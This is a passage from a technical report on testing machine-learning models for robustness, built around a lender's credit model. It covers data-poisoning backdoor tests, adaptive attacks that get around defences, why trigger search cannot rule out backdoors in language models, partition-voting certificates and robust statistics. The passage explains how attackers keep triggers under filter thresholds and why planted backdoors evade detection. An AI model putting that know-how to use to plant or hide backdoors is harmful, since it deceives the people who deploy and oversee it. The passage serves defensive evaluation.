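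At each dose they take three measurements. Clean accuracy shows whether the lender would notice anything in normal use. Attack success rate is, in this case, the share of future defaulters whom the model approves when the trigger is present. Near-trigger accuracy is accuracy on applications that contain something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself, and it shows how narrowly the planted behaviour is confined. The results, with invented figures and five seeds at each dose, might look like this:

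| Altered records | Share of training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, average and range | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80.1% | 24% (22–26%) | 80% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 80.0% | 27% (23–34%) | 80% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 80.2% | 48% (29–71%) | 79% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80.0% | 83% (70–91%) | 79% |
| 200 | 1% | 79.9% | 96% (94–98%) | 78% |

Attack success rises in a steep S-shaped curve as the dose increases, while clean accuracy stays flat. A lender that watched only accuracy would see nothing wrong at any dose. One training run isn't enough, because attack success at 50 records ranged from 29% to 71% across seeds, and a tester who used a single seed could have called the model either safe or broken.

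The clean model already approves 24% of future defaulters, so the attack isn't responsible for all the approvals. Toxicologists correct for deaths in the untreated group by dividing the extra deaths by the share who would otherwise have survived. At 100 records, the same correction puts the attack's own effect at (0.83 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or 78%.

Testers should record the amount of poisoned data both as a count and as a share of the whole dataset. Which of the two matters is an empirical question. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. A plain count also avoids confusion over the word "stealthy". Fendley and colleagues complain that some papers call an attack stealthy because it uses little poisoned data, and others because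 its poisoned records are hard to detect.

The lender can then compare the curve with what an attacker could plausibly do. If a broker supplies 2% of the training records, he controls 400 of them, four times the 100 that were nearly enough in the test. The lender could limit how many records it accepts from any one source, or add a defence and rerun the series. It might also retrain each poisoned model on clean data to see whether the backdoor persists.

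Producing this table takes 25 training runs, which is easy for a loan model but infeasible for a large language model. Developers of large models have to do the runs on smaller models or on a late stage of training, then argue that the results apply to the large model's full training.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Suppose the lender adds a filter that discards any training record with a value more than three standard deviations from the average. It then repeats the poisoning test with a trigger set at ten standard deviations, and attack success falls to the baseline. This shows only that the filter stops attackers who don't know about it, because those who do will keep the trigger below three standard deviations.

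An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Hamin and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against known attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's output responds to small changes in each input. Several of the defences failed because they made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which attackers then found by using an approximate gradient.

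Defences against poisoning can fail in the same way. One early method adds each record to the training data in turn and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. This is sensible against an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but a backdoor does not lower accuracy on clean data, so its records can pass.

To run an adaptive test, the lender gives the testers the defence's code and settings and asks them to defeat the defence and the model together. The testers can check whether their attack is any good. Its success rate should rise as the permitted changes get larger, and should approach 100% when the attacker can change everything. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a black-box one. If any of these conditions fails, a low success rate probably reflects a weak attack. The inventors of a defence have an interest in not breaking it, so I would give more weight to a test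 by outsiders who are rewarded for success.

Critics reply that few real attackers know so much, and the phishing case supports them. A white-box result is best read as a worst case and reported alongside a black-box result. But secrecy is fragile, because attackers can learn about a system from former employees, suppliers or the system's own responses. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the method. Three kinds of defence against adversarial examples have held up comparatively well under that assumption: training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, averaging a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input, and formally verifying the network. The first two usually reduce accuracy on clean data somewhat, and verification is hard to scale to large networks.

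### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

A poisoning test shows how easily someone could plant a backdoor. Neither it nor ordinary testing can determine whether the model in use already contains one.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of four, the number of possible triggers is

$$100{,}000^4 = 10^{20}$$

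At a million tests a second, trying every possible four-token trigger would take about three million years. Random prompts hardly help. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 997 four-token sequences, so a billion such prompts would have about a one in 100 million chance of including the trigger. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which might be as subtle as slightly insecure code. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it bounds the failure rate on inputs drawn at random, and the attacker will enter the trigger on purpose.

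A search can do better than guessing if the model reacts to parts of the trigger. If it reacts a little to the first token, a little more to the first two, and so on, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 400,000 tries. If near-trigger accuracy stays normal, the planted behaviour is probably close to all-or-nothing, and a search has little to guide it. Methods that reconstruct triggers also generally assume a fixed pattern, so they struggle with triggers that depend on meaning or writing style.

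Hamin and colleagues cite a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. If every past borrower from one small employer repaid, the lender may have found a good employer or a planted pattern, and it can't tell which from the records alone. They also cite a theoretical method for building backdoors designed to be undetectable, though whether it is practical is uncertain.

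The lender therefore needs evidence of where its data came from as well as test results. It can restrict who may change labels, log every change and compare the labels with the payment ledger to find defaulted loans marked as repaid. For outside data, the publisher can release a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. The lender recalculates the hash after downloading the file, and the result will differ if anything has changed since publication. This check matters for datasets distributed as lists of web links, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the content at the link.

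A matching hash doesn't show that the publisher's data was trustworthy to begin with. It also doesn't help much with a pre-trained model whose developer won't disclose the training data, and backdoors can survive further training by the customer. Zhang and colleagues point out that provenance mechanisms in generative AI also depend on institutional coordination that doesn't yet exist. A lender can insist on records from its own staff more easily than from a supplier's supplier.

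### Guarantees from splitting the data

For small amounts of poison, a lender can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one submodel on each and let the submodels vote. A fixed calculation on each record decides which part it belongs to, so poisoning one record can't move the others. An inserted or deleted record affects only one submodel, which at worst switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up n<sub>2</sub>, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change a two-way decision is

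$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the lender trains 50 submodels and assigns records to them by loan number, which the attacker can't change. On one application, 34 submodels vote to refuse and 16 to approve. Altering eight training records can change at most eight votes, so the lender still refuses by at least 26 to 24. Altering nine can produce a 25 to 25 tie, which the tie-breaking rule then decides.

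The loan number matters in this example because, in Levine and Feizi's general setting, altering a record may move it from one part to another. The alteration then counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two submodels, so the same vote guarantees safety against only four altered records.

The guarantee also applies when the lender has only records that may already be poisoned, as is usually the case. If the vote on those records is 34 to 16 and an attacker altered no more than eight of them, the original records would have produced the same decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

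 That 2023 paper treats the condition as an assumption, and a lender can check it only for the triggers it thinks to try.

The certificate applies to one decision at a time, and a vote of 27 to 23 gives a much weaker guarantee than one of 34 to 16. It also guarantees only that the decision won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified. Levine and Feizi therefore report how much poison the method can withstand on at least half of the test images. For handwritten digits, the figure was over 500 inserted or deleted training images. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, it was nine out of 50,000 training images. A variant for attackers who can change only labels withstood over 600 flipped labels for the digits and over 300 for the photographs.

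Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each submodel learns from only a fraction of it. The label-flipping variant was just over 93% accurate on the digits, where ordinary neural networks exceed 99%. Every prediction also requires running all the submodels, so using 50 of them takes about 50 times as much computation as using one model of the same size. Training on separate parts does not necessarily take more computation in total, but it can in the label-flipping variant, because each submodel uses all the unlabelled examples.

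Using more submodels allows a larger guarantee but makes each submodel less accurate. With 50 submodels, the guarantee can never cover more than 25 changes. To guarantee safety against 200, the lender would need at least 400 submodels, and each would train on only 50 of the lender's 20,000 borrowers, about ten of whom defaulted. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that every defence faces a similar limit. If accurate prediction needs n clean records, a training set of N records could tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, splitting the data and having the submodels vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided no other learning method needs less data than the submodels do.

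### Whether attacks belong under reliability

Researchers disagree about whether a model that fails under attack is unreliable or merely insecure. Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to "natural variation and incidental faults". By contrast, a Stanford project funded by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assessed more than 500 image models on five reliability metrics, one of which was robustness to adversarially altered inputs.

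The best reason for leaving attacks out comes from classical reliability engineering, which Rabanser and colleagues summarise in an appendix. It defines reliability as a probability, which can be calculated only if the distribution of demands on the system is known. With attackers it isn't known, because they watch the system and adapt, so last year's rate of successful attacks may not predict next year's. For example, if a model fails on 0.1% of honest applications and 50% of hostile ones, and 1% of applications are hostile, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. If more attackers learn of the weakness and the hostile share rises to 10%, the same model's failure rate rises to 5.1%.

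However, that argument is weaker for AI agents than for aircraft parts. Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents have no fixed distribution of demands even without attackers, but they measure reliability anyway. They also list adversarial threats as future work and accept that these threats bear on all four of their dimensions.

The best reason to include attacks in reliability testing is that many systems face them in normal use. A spam filter, for example, has to work when spammers are trying to get past it. CSET notes that tampering is usually less of a concern in medical imaging but important in content moderation, which suggests that the need for these tests depends on how the system is used. Separating reliability testing from security testing can also leave the training data untested, since the engineers may assume that the security team is testing it while the security team is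 looking after the servers.

This report defines reliability as dependable performance under stated conditions, so it seems right to include deliberate attacks in the test whenever those conditions include people with a motive to cheat. Lending clearly meets that criterion, while a model that predicts wear on a company's own pumps may not. The calculation above is still a good reason to report the two kinds of failure separately. A lender can report the failure rate for honest applications alongside the attack success rate for a stated attacker and dose, without claiming to know how many attackers there will be.

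## The case for choosing the simplest adequate model

The tests described so far look for inputs or records that break an existing model. Advocates of simplicity start earlier, with the choice of model. They don't recommend a model too crude for the job, but when two models do it equally well, they prefer the simpler one because people can understand it and work out in advance how much a bad input could change its output.

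### The Federal Reserve's two principles

The Federal Reserve follows this rule for the models it uses each year to project how much capital large banks would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. Simplicity is one of seven principles in its policy for these models, published in the Federal Register (2019). When several approaches are "equally conceptually sound", the Federal Reserve picks the least complex. Simplicity here means that a model is easy to run and staff can readily explain its results. The policy sets no limit on the number of parameters.

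The Federal Reserve treats robustness and stability as a separate principle from simplicity, so it evidently didn't think that choosing simple models would be enough to secure them. It wants year-to-year changes in its projections to reflect changes in risks, scenarios or modelling methods, and not temporary quirks in the data. This is a narrow kind of robustness that doesn't cover attackers. The codified *Stress Testing Policy Statement* also has a separate rule for data that a bank omits or reports wrongly, which calls for a conservative substitute based on what all the banks reported.

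The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) acknowledges that the 21 component models don't capture every peculiarity of each bank, partly because of the simplicity principle. The same document, a proposal from November 2025, would amend the policy's sections on model development, disclosure and validation but keep the wording of the simplicity and robustness principles. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists a 6–1 vote on September 29, 2026 to adopt the changes, with Governor Michael Barr against. A Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, says the final rules largely match the proposals, so both principles appear to stand.

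The new rules do add a stabilising device. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years. The yearly change in a two-year average is half the difference between results two years apart. If results vary independently, the typical change therefore halves, which fits the fall of about 50% in the volatility of capital requirements that, according to 鲍, the Federal Reserve expects. However, averaging would only halve the error from a wildly wrong result, with no limit on how large the remaining error could be.

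### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

US guidance on banks' own models, SR 26-2, says that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, but it doesn't tell banks to avoid complex models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that people making decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit should not rely on a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) when an interpretable one performs as well.

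Many developers keep a black-box model and add a simpler model to explain its decisions. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a simpler model that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, based on more than 130 factors. She and her colleagues found that a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. She adds that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms and have sometimes decided the outcome. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 0.5% of the time, independently, a form with 130 entries has a 48% chance of containing at least one error. With three entries the chance falls to 1.5%, though each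 entry matters more.

Rudin says interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on data like loan records, where each column has a clear meaning. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team's interpretable model came within about one percentage point of the best black boxes. Her explanation is that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one is probably simple. This is much less clear for raw images or text.

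Some evidence also suggests that people don't catch a model's errors just because they can see how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the prediction, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. This weakens the claim that a loan officer will notice an absurd result, but not the claim that a specialist can analyse the model beforehand.

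Simple models are also easier to copy. If a lender gives out exact scores, an outsider can recover a logistic regression with 30 inputs from 31 well-chosen applications, because each score supplies one equation and the model has 31 unknowns. Rudin argues that a score people can game was probably badly designed. An applicant who raises a credit score by paying bills on time has become a better risk. But good design doesn't stop an applicant from lying about income, so the lender still has to verify the entries.

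### Calculating the worst case exactly

The clearest technical benefit of a linear model is that the lender can calculate the worst effect of altered inputs instead of searching for it. As in the earlier certificate, an applicant who can change each input by at most e can move the score by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. This limit is exact because the applicant can reach it by raising every input with a positive weight by e and lowering every input with a negative weight by e. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and e = 0.1, these changes add 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to the score, a total of 0.1. If the score is the log-odds of repayment, the applicant can raise an estimated 75% chance of repayment to at most 76.8%.

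Other threat models need only small changes to the formula. If the absolute changes to the inputs can't total more than 0.1, the applicant gains most by putting the whole change into the input with the largest weight, which raises the score by 0.05. If income is easy to misstate and age isn't, each input gets its own limit. The lender can also apply the calculation to every refused applicant in its test data and count the refusals that no attack within the threat model could reverse, because the score falls short of approval by more than the largest possible gain.

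A single decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, is almost as easy to check. If the tree has 50 end points, the lender checks which of them an altered application could reach. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the equivalent problem for a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Some rules are also easy to impose on a linear model. If the weight on missed payments is zero or negative, more missed payments never raise the score. The lender can require this during training and confirm it by checking that weight. The lender can also cap an input to limit its influence. With the $200,000 cap considered earlier, income can add at most 0.94 to the log-odds in the loan model. Each missed payment subtracts 0.8, so two missed payments outweigh any income.

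However, an exact limit can be uncomfortably large. In a model with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, an attacker who shifts every input by 0.1 in a chosen direction can move the score by 1, about 30 times as far as random shifts of that size typically would. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed this effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model was simple enough for them to calculate the best attack directly. It was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary images, and on 99% after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction.

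### How one record can ruin a simple model

The calculation above takes the weights as given. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied whether simple models also withstand bad training data, and they have mostly found that they do not.

Suppose five applicants earn 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 thousand dollars. The mean and the median are both 30. If someone changes the 40 to 4,000, the mean rises to 822 and the median stays at 30. Few models are simpler than a mean, which has only one parameter, yet one bad record makes it useless.

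The usual measure of this weakness is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968. David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave a version for datasets of a fixed size. It is the smallest share of the records that an attacker has to replace to push the estimate as far as he likes:

$$\varepsilon^*=\min\left\{\frac{m}{n}:\ \sup_{X'}\left|T(X')-T(X)\right|=\infty\right\}$$

Here T(X) is the estimate from the n original records, and X′ is any dataset made by replacing m of them. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median's breakdown point approaches 50%, and no sensible estimate of a typical value can do better, because an attacker who controls half the records can make the false half look as genuine as the true half.

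A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With five incomes, it might average the middle three.

| Incomes changed to 4,000 | Mean | Mean of the middle three | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 822 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 and 40 | 1,615 | 1,352 | 30 |
| 30, 35 and 40 | 2,409 | 2,675 | 4,000 |

An estimate can also shift a lot without breaking down. If the attacker changes both the 20 and the 25 to 4,000, the median rises from 30 to 40, which is still a genuine applicant's income but is a third too high.

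Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, has the same weakness as the mean. It chooses the line with the smallest total of squared errors. Suppose the five applicants have been in their jobs for one, two, three, four and five years, in order of income. The fitted line starts at 15 and rises by 5 for each year. The formula for its slope is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,y_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

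where x is years in the job and y is income. The last applicant is two years above the average of three, and the bottom of the fraction is 10, so adding Δ to that applicant's income adds 0.2Δ to the slope. Changing 40 to 4,000 raises the slope from 5 to 797. The model then predicts that someone in their first year earns minus $772,000. Because Δ has no upper limit, neither does the damage.

The logistic regression in the loan example fails differently, because its labels can only be "repaid" or "defaulted" but its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose someone adds a defaulted borrower with a false income of $6.4 billion to the lender's 20,000 records. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With the original income weight, the penalty for this one borrower would be about 30,000. A model that ignores the inputs and gives everyone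 an 80% chance of repayment has a total penalty of only about 10,000 on all the other records. Training therefore pushes the income weight almost to zero, so the model makes almost no use of income when predicting whether other borrowers will repay.

A simpler model reduces the influence of the average record. In least squares, a record's leverage is how much its own fitted value changes when its outcome changes by one unit. The leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters, so with 20,000 records the average is about 0.0016 for a model with 31 parameters and 0.15 for one with 3,000. But an applicant with very unusual inputs can have a leverage close to 1 even when the average is low.

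With a simple model, the lender can calculate each record's leverage before looking at any outcomes, then check the records with the highest leverage against the original documents. Doing this exactly would be much harder for a large neural network. The lender still has to act on any weakness this reveals.

### Simple methods that resist bad records

One remedy is to use medians instead of means. To fit a line by the Theil–Sen method, the lender calculates the slope between every pair of records and takes the median. Five records make ten pairs. The altered record appears in four of them, and the other six still have a slope of 5, so the median is still 5. In a large dataset, the attacker has to corrupt half the pairs to defeat the method. If a share ε of the records is bad, a share (1 − ε)² of the pairs is clean, so the method breaks down when ε reaches about 29%.

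Another remedy is to change the penalty for errors. Squared error gives a record more pull the further it lies from the line, with no limit. Huber's loss, from 1964, is squared for small errors and grows in proportion to the error for large ones:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le k\\ k|r|-k^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>k\end{cases}$$

where r is the error and k is a threshold that the modeller chooses. No record can then pull harder than k. If k is 10 in the income example, the estimate of the typical income stays at exactly 30 after the change, because an income of 4,000 pulls no harder than the original 40 did. The loss itself still grows without limit, and only the pull is capped. Tukey's biweight is a properly bounded loss. It levels off for large errors, so a record far enough away has no pull at all.

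Huber's loss protects a fitted line against false outcomes but not against false inputs. A record's pull on the slope is its capped error multiplied by its distance from the average input. If someone enters 5,000 years in a job, that distance is enormous and the line swings towards that record. Least trimmed squares is one method that withstands both kinds of alteration. It fits the line to the half or so of the records that lie closest to it. It can tolerate almost 50% bad records, but finding the best half is a hard search problem.

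Robust estimates also make better filters. The lender's earlier rule of discarding records more than three standard deviations from the mean is also weak because extreme values inflate the standard deviation, which makes them harder to detect. In a sample of five, no value can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would keep the income of 4,000. In a dataset of any size, if 10% of the records share the same extreme value, the rule won't discard them either. The lender can instead measure each record's distance from the median and compare it with the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation. In the altered example, this deviation is 5, or about 7.4 after the usual scaling to match a standard deviation, and 4,000 is more than 500 scaled deviations from the median.

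None of these methods protects the model after training. A line fitted by Theil–Sen has sound weights, but it still multiplies a mistyped income in a live application by its weight. The lender needs robust fitting for the training records and caps or range checks for live applications.

### What robust methods cost when the data are clean

If the data contain no errors, a robust method wastes some information. Statisticians measure this waste by efficiency, which compares the variance of the best estimate with that of the robust one. The figures below are for estimating the centre of a normal distribution from a large, clean sample, where the mean is the best estimate.

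| Method | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Extra data needed to match the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% | None |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 10% | 94% | 6% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% off each end | 20% | 87% | 14% |
| Huber's loss, k = 1.345 standard deviations | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 57% |

The 50% figure for Huber's loss assumes that the modeller sets the threshold k from the median absolute deviation, because an attacker could otherwise inflate it. With k set this way, Huber's loss is a good compromise. On normal data, its estimate is as precise as the mean would be with 5% less data, and it resists as many bad records as the median, though an attacker can still shift it by a limited amount. The mean's advantage in precision also disappears quickly when the data have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as financial data often do.

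Robust methods lose some precision, but the bigger problem for a lender is that they give little weight to rare values, some of which are real. Suppose 80% of loans lose nothing and 20% lose $10,000. The average loss is $2,000, but the median is zero, and the average after trimming 10% from each end is $1,250. A lender that used the median to decide how much money to set aside for defaults would set aside nothing. These calculations treat a mistyped loss the same way as a real one, so someone has to investigate the extreme records before deciding to discount them.

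Resisting manipulation also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Poisoned records that make up 10% of a large dataset can move the median of one input by about 0.14 standard deviations if the other records follow a normal distribution. An attacker can do this to 30 independent inputs at once, for a combined shift of 0.14 × √30, or about 0.77 standard deviations. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists published practical algorithms whose error grows much more slowly with the number of inputs, or hardly at all. These algorithms look for directions in which the data have suspiciously high variance, and they are considerably more complicated than taking a median.

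## The case that robustness requires a more complex model

Choosing the simplest adequate model is good advice only if the model is adequate under every condition that matters. Critics of simplicity argue that for some tasks, every simple model fails when someone deliberately manipulates the data, while a more complex model would still work.

### A task that defeats every linear classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, invented tasks for which he could prove that robustness requires a more complex model. In the first, each case has a label of +1 or −1, with equal chances, and a long list of inputs. Each input independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A single input predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but thousands together are very informative. Nakkiran counts a classifier as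 simple if it is linear, which here means that it predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs.

With 40,000 equally weighted inputs, the total averages 800 in the direction of the right label and typically varies by about 200, so it has the wrong sign in about one in 30,000 cases. Random noise does little harm because its effects mostly cancel. If each input moves by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction, the error rate rises to about one in 16,000. An attacker, however, can shift every input against the label. A shift of just 0.03 per input, well below the 0.5 that Nakkiran allows, moves the total by 1,200 and makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time.

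Choosing other weights doesn't help. As in the certificate for linear models, shifts of 0.5 can move the total by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, while the inputs move it toward the correct class by at most 0.02 times that sum on average. A classifier that used only one input would resist the attack, because a shift of 0.5 can't change the sign of 1 or −1, but it would be wrong 49% of the time. Adding two more inputs with the same weight raises ordinary accuracy from 51% to 51.5% but cuts accuracy under attack from 51% to 13%.

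Nakkiran's example does have a robust classifier, which rounds each input to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, and then adds up the results. Rounding undoes any shift smaller than 1, so the classifier is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be inherent in a task. In Nakkiran's example, the trade-off exists only if the classifier must be linear.

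Rounding is simple, as Nakkiran concedes, and a loan officer could follow the new rule as easily as the old one. The example counts against linear models, but not against models that people can read. His second construction requires a much more complex classifier. Each input is a string of n zeros and ones plus a faint signal that reveals the label. The label is a function of the string, and computing it with accuracy much better than guessing takes time exponential in n. A simple classifier can read the signal and always be right. But an attacker can erase the signal with a small shift, and the classifier must then compute the hard function. Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature. His constructions prove that robust classification can require more complexity than accurate classification, but not that it usually does.

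### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit that applies to a very broad class of models. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most an output can change per unit of change in the input:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)=\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The earlier model with weights of 2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5 has a constant of about 2.7, so changing an applicant's inputs by a distance of 0.1 changes the score by at most about 0.27. A small constant guarantees that small input changes have small effects everywhere, while a large one means that the output changes sharply for at least some inputs.

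Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each with d inputs and a label between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, and σ² is the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make. If the model's average squared error on the training examples is lower than σ² by at least ε, then with high probability

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

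where the wavy sign hides constants and logarithmic factors. To get below σ², a model has to fit some of the noise, which means memorising accidents in the training labels that are no help with new cases.

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. This minimum falls to 10 with 470,000 parameters and to 1 with about 47 million, which is 60,000 × 784. If the inputs are scaled so that two typical images are 1.4 apart, a Lipschitz constant of 28 would let the output swing from −1 to 1 over a twentieth of that distance.

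About nd parameters are also enough for some smooth function to fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke build one by storing every training example and placing a smooth bump on it. Each bump is as high as the example's label and fades to zero before it reaches the next example. The resulting function has a small Lipschitz constant, but it returns zero for almost every new input, so a smooth fit can be useless as a predictor.

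### Why small models can't fit noise smoothly

The proof starts with a single function, fixed before anyone sees the data, and labels that are coin tosses. In high dimensions, a smooth function is close to its average on most inputs, provided the data are well spread. Bubeck and Sellke's name for this condition is isoperimetry:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

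Here L is the function's Lipschitz constant and c depends on how the data are spread. If L is small, the function can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The rarer of the two values has a probability of at most about e<sup>−d/L²</sup>.

Roughly half the labels are 1 and half are −1, so a function that fits them all must produce its rare value on about n/2 separate examples. Ignoring constants again, the chance of that is about e<sup>−nd/L²</sup>.

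If each of a model's p parameters can take 1,000 values, the model has 1,000<sup>p</sup> possible functions, or about e<sup>7p</sup>. The chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the number of functions multiplied by the chance that each one fits. That product is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound. For the 60,000 images and L = 5, each function has a chance of about e<sup>−1,900,000</sup> of fitting, and a model with 60,000 parameters has only about e<sup>410,000</sup> functions.

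This argument depends only on the number of functions, regardless of how they are found, so training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the bound unless the large network is exponentially large.

### What the bound assumes

The counting step requires a model whose outputs change gradually as its parameters change. The earlier one-parameter rule based on sin(θx) doesn't meet this requirement, because when θ is huge, a tiny change in it can completely change the outputs. Bubeck and Sellke exclude such cases by limiting the size of the parameters, and construct a three-layer network with enormous weights that breaks the bound. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the bound holds for two-layer networks of a common type whatever their weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Each neuron in such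 a network puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel out, so a smooth function can't contain sharp creases. For these networks, a smooth fit takes about one neuron per training example.

The bound also depends heavily on the data being well spread. Points scattered evenly over a high-dimensional sphere meet this condition, as do high-dimensional normal distributions. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, relaxed the condition to allow tails that decay only exponentially. His result keeps the full bound only for models with at most about 16 parameters per training example, whereas the smooth model of MNIST would have 784. Above that limit he proves a weaker bound, and he shows that the full bound fails for some data.

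Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). Peter reports that one of their bounds grows as n<sup>1/d</sup>, which is only 1.01 for the digits. The other grows as √(n/p), without the factor of d. Loan records fit the original condition poorly, since the incomes in the earlier example had a tail heavier than exponential.

The right value of d is also unclear. Neighbouring pixels in an image are similar, so the dimension that matters may be far below the number of pixels. In a passage they label "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke try effective dimensions of 15 to 150 for MNIST, which would reduce the 47 million parameters to between about one and nine million.

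### What does not follow from it

A model needs enough parameters to fit its data smoothly, but having them doesn't guarantee a smooth fit, so a buyer can't tell from its parameter count alone that a model is robust. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied random-features models, two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. They proved that, for high-dimensional data and many common designs, these models get more sensitive to small changes in their input as the number of training examples grows, no matter how many parameters they have. A different model, which approximates how a network behaves close to the start of training, does reach the bound if its neurons respond equally to positive and negative signals.

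The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers, because dividing every score and the threshold by ten divides the constant by ten without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from a case to the nearest input that the model would classify differently. It finds a similar law, in which a classifier that fits noisy labels needs about nd parameters to keep that distance large.

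A smooth fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data under attack. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model which fits noise can look much more robust on its training examples than on new ones. Making the model smoother doesn't correct the noise it has memorised. Suppose the noise level σ² is 1, the model's training error is 0.25, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and an attacker can move each input by a distance of 0.1. The error under attack is then at most 0.36 on the training examples and at least 1 on new ones.

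The law covers small changes to inputs. A Lipschitz constant of 1 still lets the output move by up to 100 when an input moves by 100, so it offers little protection against a missing decimal point. It offers no protection against poisoning, because the law takes the training labels as given, and a model with enough capacity to fit noise smoothly can also smoothly fit loans that an attacker has relabelled.

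### How training favours simple features

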